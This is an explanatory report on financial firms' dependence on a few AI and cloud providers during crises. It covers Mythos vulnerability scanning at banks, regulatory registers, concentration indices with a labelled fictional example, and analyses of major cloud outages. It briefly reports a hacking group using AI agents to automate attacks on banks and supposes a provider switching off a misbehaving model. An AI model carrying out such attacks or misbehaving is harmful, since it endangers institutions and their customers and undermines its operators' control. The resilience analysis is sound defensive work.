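# Relying on a few AI providers during a crisis: concentration risk, fallbacks and diversity requirements

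## What it means to depend on a few AI providers in a crisis

Concentration risk arises when many users depend on the same few suppliers. Financial regulators have long applied the idea to payment networks and cloud computing, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Some of their customers are responsible for detecting and containing emergencies. If one of these companies stops serving its customers, many responders may lose the same tool at once. The problem is worse when an AI system helped cause the emergency, because the company that supplied that system may also supply the tool for responding to it.

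Bank of America's experience in 2026 illustrates how this looks inside one firm. In April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and at first let only approved partners use it, through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Bank of America had access. By October the bank had added 1,000 outside contractors to 3,000 existing staff to fix flaws found by Mythos and similar models, according to *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026). Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the cost for the quarter at hundreds of millions of dollars, though that sum also covers work on money-laundering controls after a fine.

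Attackers were using models of the same general kind. A hacking group called CyberCartel automated attacks on more than 400 Latin American financial targets, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The group used AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. The targets were other institutions in another region, but one of the AI suppliers was the same.

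An **AI provider** is a company that develops AI models and offers them to others as a service. **Crisis response** is the work a firm or public body does to detect, contain and recover from an emergency. An **AI-caused incident** is an emergency that an AI system started or made much worse, through misuse, malfunction or unwanted behaviour. One example of misuse comes from India, where the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

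The repair work at Bank of America is a borderline case under these definitions. Fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it is strictly prevention, but the work had much of the urgency of a response because other people might find the same flaw with a similar tool.

### The layers beneath the tool

An analyst who asks a model to check banking software sees one screen, but the answer depends on five layers that may belong to several companies.

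| Layer | What it does | What happens if this layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Sends the bank's code to the model, then collects and ranks the findings | The bank loses its tool, while other customers notice nothing |
| Access service | Checks who the customer is, meters use and passes each request to a free machine | Customers get error messages although the model is intact |
| Model | Turns the request into an answer | Answers get worse after an update, or stop because the provider has withdrawn the model |
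| Cloud | Supplies networks, storage and the software that starts and stops machines | Many unrelated services stop, possibly including a rival AI provider's |
| Data centre and chips | Supply the building, power, cooling and processors | Capacity falls, and the provider has to ration or refuse requests |

A request has to pass through all five layers, so the service fails if any one of them does. Some companies operate in several layers. Google, for example, develops models, runs a cloud and designs chips. Anthropic rents much of its computing from *compute suppliers*, which are companies whose data centres or chips an AI provider uses to run its models. A bank that has a contract with only one company can therefore depend on three.

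The top two layers get less attention than the model, but they matter a good deal to anyone hoping to switch. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, another Glasswing partner, told Reuters that the team spent a whole weekend working out how to use Mythos before looking for any bugs. It had to build "a whole methodology and a whole set of capabilities" around the model. Presumably only some of that work would carry over to a rival's model. Through the access service, the provider controls who can use the model and at what price. In May 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text or code) of input to the preview version of Mythos and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the price of its best widely available model at the time.

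### Concentration and correlation

People often use "too few providers" to cover two different problems.

Concentration means that many users depend on one supplier. JPMorgan Chase was a named launch partner for Mythos, and Reuters reports that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access too. If Anthropic's access service went down for a day, five of the largest American banks would lose the same scanning tool at once. Smaller banks without a Mythos contract would also be affected, because the large banks had been passing on what the model found.

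Failures at different suppliers, including shared mistakes, are *correlated* if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI began sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a rival to Mythos, with vetted security firms and researchers. If one bank checked its code with Mythos and another used OpenAI's model, both models might miss the same rare type of flaw because they had learned from much the same public code. Both banks could then have that flaw in their code, even though they share no supplier and neither AI company has had an outage. Engineers speak of a *common cause* when one fault, order or event disables several systems at once, such as a power cut at a data centre that two AI providers both rent.

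Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. They argue that a small number of AI providers can create single points of failure, while widespread use of similar models can leave many firms with the same exposure. They rank these second and third among the features of AI that could worsen a financial crisis, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI systems. The ranking is the economists' judgement, not a measurement, and it predates Mythos. Even without the ranking, the distinction matters in practice, because moving half the banks to a second supplier would remove much of the concentration but do nothing about a flaw that both suppliers' models miss.

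Their list also includes the claim that AI models handle rare, extreme events poorly because they learn from past data. If that is right, similar models are most likely to fail together during the emergencies that responders exist to handle.

### Who already uses these models

The evidence is strongest for cyber defence at large banks. The Irish Times reports that chief executives of big American banks confirmed in April 2026 that they were working with a test version of Mythos, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the launch partners' use of it as defensive security work. Bank sources who spoke to Reuters in May described several hundred to several thousand flaws, most of low to moderate severity. Mythos was good at chaining these flaws, or combining several minor ones into a route that an intruder could use, so banks were repairing in days what had previously waited weeks. Two of the sources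 thought the extra work might force banks to take systems offline more often.

Access to Mythos widened over the summer. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that from August corporate security teams could use a newer version to scan for vulnerabilities, provided a person reviewed the results. Supervisors also pressed banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. In early July the European Central Bank gave euro area banks until the end of October to draw up defence plans, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*.

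This evidence shows banks using frontier models (the most capable ones available) to find weaknesses under time pressure. It does not show banks using a model during an attack to decide which machines to isolate or which payments to stop, and losing a scanner for three days is a different problem from losing the means to contain an attack. Evidence this direct is also harder to find for fraud teams and public emergency services. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May Anthropic launched a suite of ready-made agents for the largest banks. The launch suggests that banks may soon depend on the same supplier for much more of their work, but it is weak evidence of what staff rely on in an emergency.

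There are so few providers partly because one company was ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that other AI companies were about three months behind and Chinese models six to twelve months behind, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* (2026). Amodei has an obvious interest in that estimate, but the example that came with it is concrete. Mythos found almost 300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, where the previous model had found about 30. For the few months that the lead lasts, a security team that wants the best tool has only one provider. Amodei said defenders have roughly the same period to make repairs before others catch up.

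Smaller banks lacked the money and computing power to use Mythos, and Anthropic was deliberately restricting access to it. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, defended the limits, comparing an open release to giving individuals "ballistic missiles", FStech reports. This precaution against misuse also means that fewer defenders have first-hand access, and those who do depend on one company for it.

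### The complaint about arsonists

JPMorgan chief Dimon was less comfortable with the cost. At an event in November 2026, he likened paying for frontier models to defend against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The Financial Times first reported the story on 6 December, and 董 (2026), in *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头*, relays it in Chinese with more detail. Dimon made the remark days after a serious system failure hit JPMorgan's consumer business. The heads of two other large banks anonymously expressed the same resentment. An executive at one large American bank expected updating its systems to cost more than the bank had hoped to save through AI.

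Amodei replied that Anthropic had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including delaying Mythos so that defenders could prepare. That partly answers the comparison with arson, as does the fact that the flaws were in the banks' software before any model found them. The complaint is stronger as a description of the market. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the ESRB said in July that frontier models would probably strengthen defences eventually but would favour attackers in the short to medium term. For that period at least, progress by AI providers adds to the demand for their own protective products.

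In 董's account, a bank chief executive said that the bank had moved to cheaper models in nearly every line of business except defence against the weaknesses that the frontier laboratories had exposed. This is only one anonymous executive, but the remark suggests that buyers who are happy to switch suppliers for other work do not yet feel able to do so in security.

### The argument in four premises

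UK financial regulators use three terms to judge when a dependence like this becomes dangerous. An **important business service** is one, such as making payments, whose disruption could seriously harm customers or the financial system. An **impact tolerance** is the longest disruption of such a service that a firm judges tolerable. A **critical third party** is a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. In the UK, this is also the legal label for a supplier under direct supervision, and the EU has a comparable regime.

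These terms focus on the service rather than the tool. Suppose a bank sets a one-day impact tolerance for payments, and its AI provider is unavailable for three days. If staff can keep payments running safely without the model, the bank stays within its tolerance. If they have to shut payments down for all three days because nobody can tell which systems an intruder has reached, the bank exceeds its tolerance by two days.

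Put as an argument, the worry about AI providers in a crisis runs like this:

1. Responders rely on a few AI providers for work that they need done in an emergency.
2. Those providers can fail together.
3. Such a failure is likelier during an AI-caused incident than at other times.
4. Substitutes cannot take over in time.

If all four hold, an AI-caused incident could leave many responders without their tools at the moment they need them most.

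Each premise is easy to interpret too broadly. Relying on a provider means more than using it. Without Mythos, Bank of America's 4,000 people could go on fixing known flaws but would presumably find new ones more slowly, so the bank's reliance depends on how much harm that delay would do. Almost any providers could fail together, so the risk depends on how often they do and whether the cause lies in a layer they share. The outages at AI providers in September 2026 are an obvious place to look for evidence.

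An incident could itself disrupt an AI provider's service in several ways. Demand might surge as security teams all run their scanners at once, or attackers might target the provider directly. The provider might switch off a model that had started to misbehave. A government might order a model withdrawn, as the US government did for foreign users of two Anthropic models for about three weeks from June 2026.

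A *fallback* is whatever does the work when the main AI provider cannot. The natural candidate is a second AI provider, but it is little use if both fail together. Simpler software, a downloaded model on the bank's own machines, or people with a written procedure would avoid many of the causes of a joint failure, with some loss of speed and quality. A fallback's *substitutability* is how quickly and fully it can take over. The time available for the switch depends on the attacker as well as on the bank's tolerance for disruption.

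## Tracing which providers a crisis response depends on

To find out whether its main AI provider and its fallback could fail together, a firm has to trace the layers beneath each tool its responders use. It helps to start with the responders' tasks and look at contracts later, since one contract with an AI provider may cover both a trivial use and a vital one.

### From the response to the data centre

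In this fictional example, a medium-sized bank has an incident desk that takes charge when attackers get in or systems fail. The desk starts by listing its response functions, the separate jobs that make up a response. The list should include manual jobs, because the people doing them often work from something an AI tool has produced.

The desk then decides how long it could manage without each function. Firms set impact tolerances for services such as payments, so the desk has to work backwards from those. Suppose the bank can tolerate 24 hours without payments. Once the security alerts are sorted, staff need 8 hours to find and remove an intruder and another 12 hours to restore payments. So the bank can lose its means of sorting alerts for at most 4 hours.

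Next, the desk names the AI tool behind each function. Some tools are easy to miss because many firms get AI as a feature of software they bought for another purpose. The desk can find some of these features by asking staff which screens they open during an incident, and others by reviewing past failures. A tool that stopped working during the September 2026 outages at AI providers probably depends on one of those providers.

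Finally, the desk traces each tool to its model, cloud and compute supplier. The software vendor may provide this information if asked. Many vendors also publish lists of subcontractors to comply with data protection law, and AI providers often announce large computing deals. The desk should record the source and date of each answer, since a provider can move its work without telling customers. If the desk cannot identify a supplier, it should write "unknown" and not treat that supplier as independent of the others.

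| Response function | Longest gap | AI tool | Model | Cloud | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort security alerts | 4 hours | Assistant inside the security software | Birch | Ridge | Northfield |
| Isolate infected machines | 1 hour | None, but staff work from the sorted alerts | Birch, indirectly | Ridge | Northfield |
| Check repairs to payment code | 3 days | Code scanner | Alder | Alder's own | Unknown |
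| Draft notices to customers and regulators | 12 hours | Office assistant | Cedar | Vale | Northfield |

The desk had planned to sort alerts with the office assistant if the security assistant failed. The two tools have different vendors, models and clouds, but both run at Northfield. A power cut there would disable both the main tool and its fallback.

The table also shows that two time limits conflict. Staff isolate machines by hand and can wait no more than an hour to do it, but they choose the machines from the list produced by sorting alerts, which the bank was prepared to lose for four hours. Either the limit for sorting alerts has to come down to an hour or staff need another way to pick the machines.

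### How much firms know about their suppliers

Real firms would struggle to fill in the right-hand side of that table. The best recent evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought from others, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. About 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances.

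A bank's contract with an AI provider may entitle it to compensation after a failure, but incident staff cannot learn from it which building the model runs in, and they may not learn when the model changes. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a workshop of industry experts was examining how having little information about model design, performance changes and update schedules limits firms' ability to assess risk. Consortium members also discussed whether the concentration of computing capacity and specialist expertise could hamper firms' response to a disruption.

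The most quoted figures outside finance come from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, which surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 17 industries between February and April 2026. Only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of their dependence on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. 81% expected a seven-day outage at their main AI vendor to have a severe or critical impact, which IBM describes as "effectively halting business operations".

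IBM has a commercial interest in these answers. It sells mainframes, hybrid cloud systems (which combine a firm's own machines with rented ones) and software for managing several AI suppliers, and the report recommends all of these. The 81% is also a forecast by executives about whole companies, most of them large, so it is better evidence of their worry than of what would happen. The same executives reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the past two years, with vendor services the leading cause, and their companies evidently survived. Those disruptions may have been far shorter than seven days, so both findings can be right.

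The answers about switching are more useful for planning a fallback, because many of the executives had tried it. Of those who had switched AI vendors or tried to in the past two years, 75% found it difficult. Of all respondents, 56% thought moving their core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months. A desk doesn't have to move everything in an emergency, but one with a four-hour limit has to prepare its alternative in advance.

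### The registers that regulators require

Financial regulators have begun to require firms to record some of these dependencies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a *register of information* on all their contracts for technology services. For each contract, the firm records the supplier, the type of service, the function it supports and the countries where the supplier stores and processes data. If the function is critical or important, the firm also records how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it has an exit plan.

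DORA's register does cover suppliers of suppliers. Firms give the company they pay rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on. For critical or important functions, they must list the subcontractors whose failure would impair the security or continuity of the service. The fictional bank would give its security software vendor rank 1, Birch rank 2 and the Ridge cloud rank 3.

An incident desk could still miss a good deal if it relied on this register:

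- A firm that classes the alert assistant as supporting a minor function can stop at the vendor, and Birch never appears.
- The forms adopted in 2024 offer 19 types of technology service, and none of them is specific to AI. A supervisor looking for dependence on AI has to search by company name, which fails when the AI provider is missing from the chain.
- Firms identify companies and countries, not buildings. Birch and Cedar would appear as separate companies on separate clouds in the same country. The common data centre would come to light only if both chains included its owner, and even then the owner might have several sites.
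- Supervisors collect the registers once a year, so a computing deal signed in May may not appear until the following spring.

From 2027, UK firms will have a similar duty to tell regulators when they enter into or significantly change a *material* third-party arrangement, broadly one whose failure could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. They will also have to file a register of these arrangements each year. The duty extends beyond outsourcing, so it can cover software that a bank buys as well as work it hands over. But a firm will report an arrangement only if it recognises it as material. A cheap trial of an AI tool may fall below that threshold at first, and the night shift may later be unable to work without it.

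Both regimes start from what each firm knows about its own contracts, and the UK survey suggests that firms know rather little about the subcontractors behind them. The registers are more useful to supervisors than to any one bank, because a supervisor can combine hundreds of them and see that many banks list the same subcontractor. Neither regime covers hospitals or emergency services, which have to map for themselves which providers they depend on.

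### Two rivals and one landlord

The bottom layer, the data centres, is the hardest to trace because a provider may rent them from a competitor. On 6 May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models.

The agreement covers "all the compute capacity" at the site, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX*, and was to give Anthropic more than 300 megawatts within the month. The owner's press release, reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, put the number of Nvidia processors at over 220,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives an outside estimate of 340 megawatts and computing power equal to 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings.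 The two chip figures are compatible because some of the processors are newer and more powerful than the H100. SpaceX's AI arm still owns the chips, according to Epoch AI.

The companies announced no price, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms. For a customer, the lease length and notice period matter at least as much as the price because they determine how quickly SpaceX could take the capacity back.

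Anthropic used the capacity immediately. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it attributed higher limits to this deal and other recent ones. It doubled how much paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could do in five hours, and stopped cutting some subscribers' limits at peak times. It also considerably raised the limits on its API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model. A bank's security tool would normally use that connection.

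Suppose a bank uses Claude to sort alerts and keeps Grok as its fallback. The bank would count two independent suppliers if it listed only AI providers, but SpaceX owns data centres that serve both. A financial, legal or security crisis at SpaceX could therefore affect the bank's main tool and its fallback at once.

How serious this is depends on how much the two services share. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had already moved its own training to another site, Colossus 2, when it leased out Colossus 1. A fire at Colossus 1 would therefore probably not interrupt Grok's training, though Musk's remark doesn't establish where Grok handles customers' requests.

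Anthropic also has agreements with other suppliers of computing capacity. The trade publication VKTR lists one with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, of which nearly 1 gigawatt was due by the end of 2026, and another with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts from 2027. Anthropic also has a $30 billion arrangement with Microsoft and Nvidia and a $50 billion plan with the data-centre company Fluidstack. Colossus 1 supplies roughly a third of what Amazon alone was due to provide by the end of 2026. Losing it would more likely bring back tight usage limits than shut Claude down, but those limits would hurt a security team making unusually many requests.

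The list of landlords shows that the problem extends beyond SpaceX. Google develops the Gemini models, so a bank that pairs Claude with Gemini will have Google among the companies behind both. A bank normally cannot tell which site answered a given request, so its map can show which owners might be involved, but not which one is on a particular day.

Researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen looked at this pattern more generally in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. They interviewed 50 people between July and September. Their findings, as reported in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), cover both concentration and correlated failure. They warn that firms which count their AI vendors may overlook both, and recommend mapping models, data sources, infrastructure and business processes together.

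Interviews are good for finding out how a failure might spread, including by routes that a questionnaire would miss. They cannot establish how often such failures happen or what they cost, and the researchers did not try to measure either. Thirty-six of the 50 interviewees were Zurich executives, who share an employer and presumably many of its assumptions, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among 36 strangers. Insurers have good reason to think hard about simultaneous losses, but they also sell cover against them. The study supports mapping how failures could spread, but gives no basis for estimating their probability.

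### What the market shares show

Market-share figures help estimate how many other responders would lose the same supplier. The broadest recent figures for finance come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of 342 financial firms that answered its question on models, 76% used OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic. Use was lower at traditional institutions such as banks (64%, 47% and 24%) than at financial technology companies. In the same report, economists from the Bank for International Settlements calculated that five providers accounted for more than 80% of the models in use.

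Firms could name several providers, so these percentages are not market shares. On average, each firm named 2.6 of the ten providers listed. The percentages for OpenAI and Google add up to 133, so at least 33% of firms must have used both. These firms might be able to switch to one if the other failed, but they may equally have been using OpenAI for programming and Google for documents, with no plan to swap them.

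Financial supervisors use the same suppliers, though less. Of 130 regulators in the Cambridge survey, 48% used OpenAI's models and 24% used no models of this kind. Most were still exploring or piloting AI, so an outage would probably not disrupt their crisis work much yet.

Cloud computing, the layer below the model, is just as concentrated. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that more than 80% of the industry respondents used at least one of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon led with 46%. Traditional institutions were more likely than financial technology companies to use their own machines (35% against 16%), which could make it easier for them to run a downloaded model in an emergency.

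DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) describes a Bank of England and FCA survey that received answers from 196 UK firms, 105 of which completed it in full. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems the firms reported and 53% of those the firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of reported relationships. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers.

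The rise from 73% to 79% is easy to overinterpret because, as the regulators warned, respondents and scope differed between surveys. Counting relationships is also a crude measure, since a small trial counts as much as the system that screens every payment. Wraight notes that the ten firms reporting the most AI systems had 43% of the total. According to DIGIT, 80% of full respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. All these figures describe ordinary use, so a supervisor can't tell from them how many incident desks would stop working if a provider failed.

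### Measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index

Economists often condense a list of market shares into one number, the *Herfindahl index*. They square each supplier's share and add up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 0.1 when ten suppliers have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers extra weight, which makes sense here because a large supplier's failure affects more users at once. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated (written as 1,800 because they multiply the index by 10,000).

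The UK cloud figure is above that threshold however the shares are divided. If three companies share 79% of relationships, H is lowest when each has 26.3%, and even then those three alone contribute 0.21. The same calculation does not work for the Cambridge figures for models, because they add up to far more than 100%.

Another example with the fictional AI providers shows what the index leaves out. Of 100 incident desks that each use one provider, 40 use Alder, 30 use Birch, 20 use Cedar and 10 use Dogwood.

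H = 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives 3.3, so this market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 suppliers of equal size. But Birch and Cedar both run at Northfield, so a fire there would stop 50 desks. If Alder and Dogwood each have their own site, the shares by data centre are 40%, 50% and 10%.

H = 0.40² + 0.50² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42

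That is equivalent to only 2.4 equal-sized suppliers. Counting by AI provider understated the concentration by 0.12, twice the product of Birch's and Cedar's shares (2 × 0.30 × 0.20). The understatement is therefore largest when two big providers share a site.

Calculating the index by data centre can still understate the risk. Suppose Alder spreads its work evenly over four sites. Its contribution falls from 0.16 to 0.04 and the index drops back to 0.30, although a fire at Northfield would still stop half the desks. Alder's customers are better off only if three of its sites can carry the load of four. If the service needs all four, it has more ways to fail than before, because losing any one site would stop it.

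For crisis planning, a supervisor should probably look at the index alongside a simpler number, the largest share of responders that any one failure could stop. In this example, that share is 40% by AI provider and 50% by data centre. To calculate it for real banks, the supervisor would need to know which buildings each AI provider uses and whether the others could take over its work. Firms don't have to report either of these in DORA's register.

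## What major cloud outages show

A supplier's failure exposes dependencies that registers and questionnaires miss. Cloud computing, on which many AI services run, has the best public record of such failures because the largest suppliers usually publish detailed reports afterwards. These reports are good evidence of what broke, since they include mistakes that a company would have no reason to invent, but they contain much less about the harm to customers.

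### The empty address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud supplier, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several *availability zones*, sites that AWS keeps apart so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the others. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the northern Virginia region began at 7:48 am London time and disrupted services for 14 and a half hours. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, AWS traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use.

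Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, each in a different zone, publish these lists independently, so that losing one zone does not stop the updates. The fault came from an unlucky sequence:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the published one, then ran into long delays.
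2. Another copy published a much newer list.
3. The delayed copy, relying on its out-of-date check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The faster copy began its usual clean-up and deleted very old lists, including the one now in use.

The deletion left DynamoDB in northern Virginia without an address. It also prevented all three copies of the system from publishing a correction, so engineers had to fix the problem by hand. The three copies protected AWS against the loss of a site, but they all wrote to the same record.

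Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours 37 minutes. By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 uses DynamoDB to check on its physical servers every few minutes. As the checks failed, EC2 gradually stopped treating servers as available for new machines. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to re-register so many servers at once that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted the management software in stages.

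That left a backlog of network settings, so new machines started but could not communicate. AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among machines, then began to fail their health checks and removed working capacity. Machines running before the fault stayed healthy throughout, but launches of new machines did not return to normal until 10 hours 48 minutes after the start.

A customer's experience therefore depended on which services it needed. The fictional bank's incident desk could go four hours without sorting security alerts. A tool that was already running and needed only the database would have recovered within that time, but one that had to start new machines would not have.

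The effects reached well beyond Virginia. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble with online banking, and the tax authority, HMRC, had problems with its website. The outage also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. An incident team that had chosen Signal as a backup for its own chat system could have lost both. Companies with call centres on Amazon Connect in the region had a similar problem, because customers who rang to ask what was wrong heard busy tones or silence.

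### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, the security company that later helped test Mythos, caused a larger emergency with a much smaller mistake. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of an intruder, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it small files describing the behaviour used in new attacks. One of these files made Windows computers crash.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of information when it supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files and CrowdStrike's tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never had to read it. A separate program that checked files before release was designed on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21.

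CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Withdrawing the file did little for most of them, because Falcon starts early in the boot process to catch malicious software, and a computer would often crash again before it could download the correction. Staff had to start machines in a recovery mode and delete the file, often one at a time. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key, which some organisations kept on servers that had crashed too. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

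Alaska's state troopers warned that many 911 call centres were not working correctly. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that hospitals cancelled appointments. Many family doctors in England lost access to appointments and patient records. Paper notes and handwritten prescriptions were a simple fallback that kept surgeries open, though they worked more slowly. The health service said at the time that it knew of no effect on 999 emergency calls.

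Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A concentration index based on that share would have been close to zero, but CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run essential services.

The Falcon outage is the closest precedent for an incident caused by a defender's own AI tool. Responders had given Falcon deep access to their machines because they trusted it to protect them, and that access allowed a bad file to crash the machines.

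### Three faults that spread worldwide

Three outages in 2025 followed a similar pattern. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice by Ventrata, a ticketing company that lost some of its payments, includes Google's report on the June outage. In *Azure Front Door*, Microsoft engineers Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe the October failure of the service that directs internet traffic to Microsoft's and its customers' websites. Cloudflare (2025), whose network protects and speeds up websites, published an account of its November outage within hours.

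| Outage | Trigger | Spread | Duration | What restored service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Blank fields in a new policy crashed the software that approves requests | The policy reached every region within seconds | Up to 2 h 40 min in the slowest large region, longer for some products | Engineers switched off the faulty check and slowed the restart |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | A sequence of changes to customer settings produced incompatible data | The data passed every staged check, then crashed servers worldwide | 8 h 24 min | Servers reloaded hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about 4.5 h |
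| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file for detecting bots | The network distributed the file automatically to all its machines | About 3 h for most traffic, 5 h 38 min in total | Engineers inserted an older file and restarted the software |

The Azure times come from Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's summary of Microsoft's review. TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* carries Google's first summary, which put the Google outage at three hours, but Ventrata did not declare its own services fully resolved until about four hours after the fault began. A firm should plan its fallback around its own recovery time, which may be longer than the supplier's.

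Companies usually protect themselves from bad updates by releasing them in stages. Google released its faulty code region by region, two weeks before its outage. But the code did no harm until a particular kind of policy arrived, and Google sent policies to every region almost at once. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, but not the small files that defined what it looked for. Microsoft staged its change to Azure Front Door, and each stage passed its health check, but the crash came afterwards, during a delayed clean-up step.

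Cloudflare refreshes its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and CrowdStrike updates Falcon for the same reason. Security companies would catch more mistakes if they released updates more slowly, but their customers would be exposed to new attacks for longer. Suppliers of AI tools for defence will have to make the same trade-off.

### Losing the means of recovery

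Most of these outages were caused by failures in the *control plane*, the software that grants permissions, starts machines and directs traffic. Work already under way can often continue without it, which may make the failure look less serious than it is. BTW Media points out that applications become brittle when they need a new machine, a change of settings or a failover that itself requires the control plane, all of which responders need in an emergency.

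More recent failures suggest that the problem persists. On 30 September 2026, a burst of delayed updates overloaded a control service for Microsoft's network gateways, disrupting more than 30 regions over almost six hours. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the effects. Some gateways lost their connections to customers' own networks. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they recovered without the central service by using settings they had stored locally.

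Responders also lost some of the tools they would have used to understand or work around the fault:

- AWS customers could not open or update support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but another system gave it wrong account information and it locked out legitimate users.
- Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too.
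- The Azure outage disrupted Azure's management portal and its identity service, The Stack reports.
- Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

The failure of AWS's support site is the most instructive of these. Its designers had planned for the site to bypass the account system if that system stopped responding, but not if it returned wrong responses. A firm that switches to its fallback only when its AI provider returns an error is likewise unprepared for wrong responses.

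Some of Cloudflare's engineers also spent time wrongly suspecting an attack. Its systems kept recovering and failing again because, at first, only some of the databases produced the bad file. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down as well. An incident desk that loses an AI tool during a real intrusion would have even more reason to blame an attack for the loss, and might isolate systems it needed to keep running.

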